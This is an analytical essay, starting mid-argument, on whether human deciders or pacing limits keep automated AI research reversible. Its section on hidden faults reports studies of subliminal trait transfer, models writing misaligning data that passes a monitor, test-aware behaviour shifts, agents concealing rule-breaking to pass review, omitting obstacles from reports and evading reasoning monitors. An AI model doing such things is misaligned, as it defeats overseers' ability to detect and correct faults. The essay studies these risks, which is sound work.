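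Leaded petrol had a different problem. Warnings came within two years, but the response took half a century. Businesses that profited from lead had a strong reason to dispute the evidence. More time before the product spread would have helped only if someone had been willing to use that time.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society, and with it their ability to respond, through many small steps, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

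Their argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their formal rights, since they can strike, refuse to cooperate or take their money elsewhere. As AI does more of the work, these institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because a company that keeps human staff may lose to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in others, for example if wealthy automated companies use their money to shape laws and public opinion. By the time most people want to reverse these changes, they may no longer have enough influence to do so.

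The earlier model assumed that the budget *B* for undoing a choice stays fixed. In this scenario it shrinks. If it shrinks at a rate *h* while dependent work grows at a rate *g*, the point of no return becomes

*T*\* = ln(*B*/*c*) / (*g* + *h*),

where *B* is now the budget at the start. Suppose the budget starts at 100 times *c* and *h* is 0.1 a year. Even if *g* is zero and nothing further is ever built on the choice, undoing it becomes unaffordable after 46 years. A limit on the speed of AI research would lower *g*, but *h* would fall only if the limit also slowed the replacement of people.

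This challenges the claim more seriously than leaded petrol does. People might hand work to AI slowly and approve each step, yet doing so would make later correction harder. Who does the work would then matter even if it didn't affect how reversible any single choice is. But the argument is about a possible future rather than a recorded case, and people might use AI to notice the trend and organise against it. That would be difficult if everyone who held back from handing over work lost out to those who did not.

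### How far the cases apply to AI research

Mistakes in AI research are harder to see than mistakes in trading. Knight's staff could watch the unwanted positions grow, and the exchanges could use the prices at 2:40 p.m. to decide which trades to cancel. Researchers have no similar display of the flaws in a dataset, and they may have no earlier model that shows exactly what the new one would have been like without them.

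The Knight and CrowdStrike cases are also little evidence of compounding. Knight made more and more bad trades, but it did not build new trading systems on top of them. The damage came from speed multiplied by time. That supports the trade-off between slower work and faster detection, but it does not show that damage in AI research grows exponentially.

The largest difference is that an AI decider might have goals that a correction would get in the way of. Knight's program would have stopped as soon as someone disconnected it, and the trading programs in 2010 did not try to get around the five-second pause. But OpenAI's agents set up a new message board after the company rebuilt the software store that held the first one. The trading cases therefore apply best to honest mistakes, such as the flawed data filter. If an AI system wanted to keep a fault, slowing it down would help only if people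 could use the extra time to find what it had done. Traders change their behaviour when they expect a halt, and an AI system that expected a pause might do the same.

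## What human deciders add besides slowness

People who want humans to keep the important decisions often give reasons that would hold even if AI systems worked no faster than people. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also quotes him saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. He also worried about speed. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this.

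Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". He said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

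Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took a similar position in Beijing in March 2024. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that AI systems should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve themselves. The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents now help to do. The word "assistance" seems to require people to take part in the work rather than only approve it.

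These demands combine several things a human decider might contribute: choosing better than an AI system, making different mistakes, understanding what the company is building, and being someone the public can hold to account. A rate limit provides none of these directly, but human deciders don't always provide them either.

### Judgement

On research problems with a clear score, the best AI system now chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or a model designed the experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them all, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and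 compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts' best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. Much of the recent gain has therefore come from reaching a given result sooner, which shows better judgement but also raises the pace of the work.

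The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. Training the same model twice can give slightly different scores by chance. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A company that mistakes a lucky run for a real improvement may base a lot of later work on it, so this weakness matters more for reversibility than the efficiency score suggests.

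TasteVal also gave both sides a fast and reliable measure of progress, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two older models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Anthropic's agents also had a score to improve when they outperformed two human researchers in the weak-supervisor experiment. Two people are too few to represent what good researchers can do.

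Agents have done much worse on research questions that come without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's versions as they would conference submissions, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation". The graders rejected both of the agent's papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

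The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

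Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with an OpenAI model, which failed in nearly all the same ways, but both companies have released stronger models since. The results suggest that human judgement adds most when someone has to notice that the question or the measure of success is wrong. The flawed data filter in the earlier example is a mistake of this kind, because it could improve every score the company tracks while making the model overconfident.

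These studies measure research skill, but a skilled researcher can still make unsafe choices. The earlier example assumed that 2% of a company's choices were bad, and neither TasteVal nor the shadow evaluations can provide a real figure for people or AI systems. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for one kind of bad behaviour, earning a score by breaking the rules, and found none in the strongest models' official submissions. This is mildly reassuring, but they had designed the tasks and instructions to discourage cheating.

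A direct test would give people and AI systems the same development choices and count how many of each group's decisions later caused harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear even how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. It proposes that companies look back over the defects they have found and record how serious each one was, who or what had reviewed it, and how long it took to discover. Such records could show whether human deciders reduce the 2%. Until then, the claim that people choose more safely than AI systems is plausible for some kinds of choice but largely untested.

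### Independence

A person who is worse than a model at spotting flaws can still be useful by missing different ones. Suppose that a model reviews changes to training data and misses 20% of the flaws. Half of the flaws it misses fall in a blind spot that every copy of the model shares, so no copy will ever find that 10%. Each copy also misses one in nine of the remaining flaws, independently of the others. The chance that three copies all miss a flaw is then

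0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10.1%. If the three reviewers had the same individual skill but no shared blind spot, the chance would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The table also shows how strong the reviewers' agreement is as evidence, assuming that one change in ten has a flaw and that reviewers never reject a sound change.

| Reviewers who all approve | Flaws that all of them miss | Chance that an approved change has a flaw |
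|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 20% | 2.2% |
| Three copies | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 copies | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| Three independent reviewers, each missing 20% | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| Three copies and an independent person who misses 30% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The person in the last row is a worse reviewer than any single copy, but catches 70% of the flaws the three copies miss. Another 97 copies would catch only about 1% of those flaws. Slowing down would not help if the same copies did all the reviewing, because they would miss the same flaws however long they took.

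However, the person can only catch flaws in changes they read. If they read one change in a hundred, the share of flaws that gets through falls from 10.12% to 10.05%. At a slower pace they could read a larger share, so a rate limit would make the human reviewer more valuable. This counts against the idea that a rate limit and a human reviewer can replace each other.

The size of the blind spot in this example is invented, but the developers of a language model called Atria Dawn found some signs of a shared blind spot in their own work with AI agents. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes most of the agents' proposals as variations within a direction that a researcher had already chosen, and warns that adding agents can produce more attempts without widening the search. But copies of one model do not always behave alike. At Google DeepMind's simulated conference, where all the agents ran on the same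 model, some cheated and others objected.

In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents asked other AI systems to comment on their drafts dozens of times, and their self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on, so a better reviewer would have made little difference unless it could also make them stop.

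An independent check also doesn't have to come from a human. A model from another company might have different blind spots, although models trained on much the same text may share some. People who work together can share blind spots too, as when OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery.

People become less independent when they rely on models to tell them what is happening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looks at raw code any more. Someone who reads only a model's summary of a change will probably miss whatever the model missed. The case in the last row of the table would then revert to the case in the second.

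### Understanding

A person can have the final say without knowing much about what they are approving. The Atria Dawn developers studied 769 records of tasks by 56 people, along with their agents' activity logs. People made 85.5% of the final choices about methods and 93.4% of those about goals. The most common pattern for methods, at 55.4% of the decisions, was that an agent proposed the method and a person selected it.

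Meanwhile, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 among 22 participants between 7 August and 4 September 2026. If someone checked five actions after each prompt throughout, the share they checked would have fallen from 45% to 18%. The figures for final choices cover the whole project, so they can't show whether people's share of those choices changed over the same four weeks.

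The participants reported substantial revisions to 56.5% of the agents' main outputs, and human help resolved 76% of the most serious difficulties. Usually the person supplied missing information, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. But agents made about three-quarters of the substantial revisions themselves after human feedback. Many researchers also let their agents run without having to ask permission, so that long jobs would not stall. The developers warn that human involvement could become a "placebo" if people can no longer find errors in the agents' work.

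Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), who found that people checked more and showed less of this bias when they felt accountable for their decisions. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average. This is a particular concern for companies that expect today's junior researchers to supervise much more capable systems later.

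Human review also seems to be thinning in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024 with late 2025 and early 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the later period. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. Reviewers may be writing as many comments as before but spreading them over much more code. Better code could also need fewer comments. The study can't show what happens inside the leading companies.

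Understanding affects reversibility because people need it to repair a mistake. Knight Capital's staff understood their system so poorly that one attempted fix spread the fault. Suppose a company takes six weeks to detect a fault. Repairing everything it affected takes two more weeks if staff understand the system and six more if they don't. At a compounding rate of 0.4 per week, undoing the choice costs about 25*c* in the first case and 122*c* in the second, so a company with a budget of 100*c* can afford the repair only if its staff understand the system.

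Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether this understanding exists. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible at short notice. The meeting would resemble a thesis defense. Contributors could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor would have to explain the design, how the team tested it and why they made the main decisions. They would not have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

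If a team failed, it would have to pause that work and the release of anything that depended on it until auditors had confirmed that it had fixed the problem. In the data-filter example, auditors might ask what kinds of pages the rule removes. A researcher who had read a sample of those pages could answer, and might have noticed how many contained admissions of error.

A company would not need to audit every project to detect a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of its projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure therefore requires 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. This assumes that one project's failure doesn't affect the chance of another's.

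The proposal has practical weaknesses, many of which Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. The audits have no track record, and few outsiders know enough to conduct them. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail its teams, and staff might cram beforehand. A person can also understand a choice well and still be wrong about it. Even so, the audits address a gap in the usual definition of human control. At level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, a human supervises and approves the output, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand it.

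If companies enforced them, the audits would also limit the pace of development, because no team could keep building for long on work its members couldn't explain. A rate limit would not necessarily produce understanding, because people could use the extra time to start another project instead of studying what the agents had done. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the time automation saves, which researchers could spend on either oversight or further advances.

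### Accountability and legitimacy

In the earlier example, a researcher and an AI agent wrote identical data filters, which led to equally overconfident models. But if the researcher wrote the filter, users harmed by the fault could demand an explanation from the person who made the choice, and the company could give the job to somebody else. Many people would see this as a reason to prefer the human decision even though the results were the same, because they value accountability for more than its effect on outcomes.

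Legitimacy is the right to make a decision on other people's behalf. Someone can object that an unelected ruler lacks legitimacy without claiming that the ruler governs badly. Similarly, a person could accept that an AI system would make better choices about society's future and still want elected governments to make them, as Burnham does.

Someone who judges choices only by their results might reply that accountability matters because it makes people more careful, and Mosier's experiments partly support this. But even on this view, a rate limit would leave out something useful, because slowing automated research doesn't by itself make anyone answerable.

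It is less clear that either value requires a human to make each development choice. Nobody elected the employees of AI companies, so having a researcher rather than an AI agent choose the training data does little for democratic legitimacy. Burnham's argument supports public control over the companies more directly than human control within them. Automation could also leave a handful of people in charge of AI development with few checks, as Chan and colleagues warn. Humans would still make the decisions, but the public might have less say than before.

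The demand for human control also leaves open which humans should have it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants an international agreement and human control "at every level" of AI development. President Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails and written that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. Both men want an elected human in charge, but they disagree about almost everything else in how AI should be controlled.

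Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, argues that certain decisions must never go to a machine, which is a narrower claim than that people must make every choice. His example is a person whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database, and who risks being reduced to a piece of data. Choosing a filter for training data doesn't obviously belong in that category. For the development of AI, he asks for common standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people responsible, so that others can examine and challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm.

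Accountability of this kind requires more than a human signature. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". A person who can't explain a choice can't answer for it, and has not really exercised the authority that would make the decision legitimate. They may simply end up taking the blame for a system they can't understand or control, which Bodkin and colleagues, citing the researcher Madeleine Elish, call a "moral crumple zone".

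Calling a signature "meaningless" is perhaps slightly too strong, since it shows investigators whom to question first, and fear of blame may lead some people to look more closely before they sign. But if the aim is to compensate people for harm, the company can be liable whether or not an employee approved the particular choice. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for failing to control its trading system, without needing to find a person who had approved each of the 4 million trades. Companies could similarly take responsibility for their AI agents' choices, as long as they kept good enough records for outsiders to see what had happened.

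Outsiders also need enough time to challenge a choice while the company can still afford to undo it. In the first worked example, they have 46 weeks at the lowest compounding rate and 4.6 weeks at the highest. A regulator might investigate a complaint and order a remedy in 46 weeks, but would rarely do so in 4.6, even if a person had made the choice and could explain it perfectly.

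## Errors an AI decider could hide or pass on

Who makes a choice affects how reversible it is if an AI system's mistakes take longer to find than a person's, as in the earlier example with correction times of eight and 24 weeks. This is probably the most serious objection to the causal part of the claim. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave an early version of it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warning after an expert workshop that automation could compromise AI development in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". For example, AI agents might falsify safety experiments or plant dangerous goals in training data.

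### Honest mistakes that reviewers miss

An AI system's mistakes can be hard to find even if it isn't hiding anything. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that agents doing safety research without trying to sabotage it will make errors that are harder to spot than human researchers' errors. They are mainly concerned about work with no clear measure of success, such as judging whether good test results mean that a model will behave well elsewhere.

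Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would miss 20, and training removes 90% of the 80 visible ones. The system now makes 28 errors, and reviewers miss 71% of them instead of 20%, but the number they miss is still 20. Training would add hidden errors only if it also turned some visible errors into hidden ones, perhaps by teaching the system to make weak results sound convincing.

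Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors too, and that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite a test in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and, 29% of the time, falsely claimed to have finished. Their argument is mainly a prediction about harder work, and they don't measure how long human or AI errors last.

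### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through training data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
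2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through its main training.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

When the animal was a wolf, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4% afterwards, with the model's usual standing instructions. A person who checked every line of the training data would find no mention of wolves.

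Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) describe in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The idea is easiest to see when training has given the teacher its trait. Suppose this changed its weights by a small amount *d*, while the student still has the original weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to imitate those outputs pushes its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this push and *d* is

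*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher, including whatever makes the teacher love wolves, even if the outputs are only numbers. The calculation no longer applies if the two models started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for instance.

Later experiments have weakened this condition. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with very small models and compared each student with control students trained on number lists from a model without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students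 did so, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

A shared starting model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method that is becoming more common. With this method, a preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing the animals' names from those probabilities sharply reduced the effect in some experiments, so anyone who knew to check those names could have detected part of the signal.

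Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when they changed the student's standing instructions. Without any instructions, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't essential, but the effect is clearly sensitive to how developers train the student.

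A teacher model can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at computer chess and trained students on number lists it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on other teachers' numbers cheated in at most 7.3%. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that models picked up harmful tendencies from AI-written records of agents at work even after researchers had removed the harmful actions.

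AI companies often meet subliminal learning's condition of a shared starting point, because successive versions of a model can have the same base. OpenAI hopes to build later versions on the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled because of deceptive behaviour. However, a trait acquired through subliminal learning comes from the model that writes the data, so a person who approves a flawed model's dataset passes on the same trait as an AI system that approves it. Human deciders would help only if they used less AI-written data, and a company could require the same of AI deciders.

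The students in *Beyond Owls* were also weaker copies of their teachers. A trait that spreads only this way should fade over several generations unless training rewards it, as OpenAI's training rewarded goblins.

### Data that passes the checks

An AI system might be able to deliberately plant a fault that gets past a company's screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

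The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided by telling Claude what to do and letting it practise against the monitor. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and they never deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that Claude can do this, but it doesn't show that Claude would try. In a company, each failed attempt would also give someone a chance to notice what the system was doing.

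Screening can also fail because data that are harmless alone may have an effect when combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a certain name, and never otherwise. In a similar experiment, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from about 7% to 16%.

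A company that checked the first dataset alone would find nothing wrong, even if it trained a test model on it. It would have to test the combination, because the fault appears only when the pieces come together, as happened with the changes that together made GPT-4o flatter its users.

People and AI auditors are not yet good at finding sabotage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* describes a study of 11 sabotaged codebases for safety research. The best AI auditor would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI help did slightly worse than that auditor.

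### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a finished model are less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. In November 2026 METR examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that settings one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next.

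Recognising a test hides a model's faults only if the model then behaves better. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 apparently does so in at least one setting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which models were told that they were in a test of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

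Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse.

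Test awareness can make a model's behaviour look worse, not just better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did so less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. OpenAI could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

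If a fault does not show up in testing, people will have to find it in real use. A longer period of limited use would help, provided people monitored the system for faults.

### People hide things and err unseen too

Concealment is also a danger when humans decide. Clymer and colleagues list both rogue employees and AI agents as possible culprits, and Anthropic's contractors misused their access for weeks before an outsider reported them.

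People can also choose data whose effects are hard to predict from reading it. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used no AI teacher, only bird names from an 1838 book, and mixed outdated names with current ones. When the trigger name appeared, one model answered general questions in a 19th-century manner 72% of the time. *Position* (2026) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

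Most evidence of hidden faults in AI systems comes from experiments in which researchers set out to produce them. Anthropic (2026) describes its survey of misaligned agents as showing what researchers find when they actively look under controlled conditions. The survey also mentions a real incident in which an agent published a hostile article about a software maintainer who had rejected its code, but that behavior was not hidden.

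Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' written reasoning and in computer logs. This is reassuring, but METR, where Rein works, can study only incidents that somebody noticed.

There is also some evidence that AIs conceal things without being asked to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to improve the safety of other models. Some hid a rule-breaking step, such as using data from the test, so that their method would pass an automated review. More capable models may also be harder to monitor. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of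 its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

### How slowing down could still help

Some rate limits would directly reduce the risk of sabotage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing only older models to do AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

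That is a good reason for such a limit, but it also means the objection is partly right. The limit would help because a less capable AI system would be doing the work, so it matters who decides as well as how fast. It would also do little about traits that an older model passes on unintentionally. And if a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw the model until the company had good safeguards, not just slow down.

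Extra time also lets researchers improve their tools. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions a method that recovers a teacher model's hidden trait from the data it wrote. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that flags, before training, examples likely to cause misalignment.

A fault may be fairly quick to repair once somebody finds it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining removed most of the misalignment researchers had induced in small models. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that one apparently immediate repair was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

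A rate limit works better against hidden faults if research on detecting them can continue at full speed. Suppose a tool that can reveal a hidden fault is 40 weeks away, *g* is 0.2 and the company's budget is 100*c*. By the time the tool arrives, undoing the fault will cost about 2,980*c* at full speed but only 55*c* at half speed, which the company can afford. But if the tool depends on the same automated research that the limit slows, it will take 80 weeks to arrive, and the cost will again be about 2,980*c*.

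### When the objection wins

It matters a great deal whether AI systems' faults are slow or impossible to find. Suppose each fault has a constant weekly chance of discovery, and people's faults take eight weeks to find on average while an AI system's take 24. The chance that nobody finds a fault before the point of no return is *e*^(−*T*\*/*m*), where *m* is the average time to discovery. The table uses the same budget of 100*c* and ignores response time. In the last column, a tenth of the AI system's faults are never found, and the rest take 24 weeks on average.

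| *g* (per week) | *T*\* | People's faults missed | AI's faults missed | AI's faults missed if a tenth stay hidden forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 weeks | 5.6% | 38% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 46 weeks | 0.3% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 92 weeks | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 230 weeks | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 10% |

If the AI system's faults are just slow to find, a strict enough rate limit makes up for the difference, though it may mean giving up a lot. But if a tenth of them stay hidden forever, no rate limit can bring the share below 10% in this model.

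People probably also make some mistakes that nobody ever finds, so the comparison depends on how many of these each decider leaves. If an AI system made half as many bad choices as people, it would leave more permanently hidden mistakes only if the share that stayed hidden was more than twice as large as it is for people.

Nobody has measured these shares, but evaluators can at least test whether a company would notice deliberate subversion. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, has begun doing this at OpenAI with a team of six over four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim it will assess is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

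The objection would defeat the causal part of the claim only if AI systems left faults that took longer to find than those people leave when working at the same speed. It would defeat the policy part as well only if enough of those faults stayed hidden however long people looked. That could happen if AI systems became better at hiding faults, or passed them on in less readable forms, at least as fast as people became better at finding them.

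## How rate limits on automated research would work

Advocates of rate limits on AI development usually call them "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht explains that pacing means choosing how fast progress goes, while a pause stops progress and restarts it later. He expects governments to try pacing before long, but complains that nobody knows what it would involve.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter leaves this open too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories ask for tools to pace development but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", according to a post quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Under such a limit, the compounding rate *g* would still rise, but by less than it otherwise would.

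Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made more specific proposals in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), from September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about these dangers from the weaker models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

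*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, third-party evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Some of the proposals from Amodei and others limit when a company may use a new model for research or how much computing power that research gets. Others limit how capable models may become or how much danger a company may create.

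### A wait before a new model joins research

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model immediately for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency increase it substantially.

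If a company takes *c* weeks to build each model, then waits *w* weeks before using it to build the next, it completes 52/(*c* + *w*) generations a year instead of 52/*c*.

| Build cycle *c* | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 12 weeks | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Close to zero | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.0 |

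A two-week wait reduces the number of generations by only 8% if the cycle is 24 weeks, but by a third if it is four weeks. The wait therefore matters most if AI makes the cycle much shorter. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating out of control. But even with a very short cycle, a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait allows up to about four.

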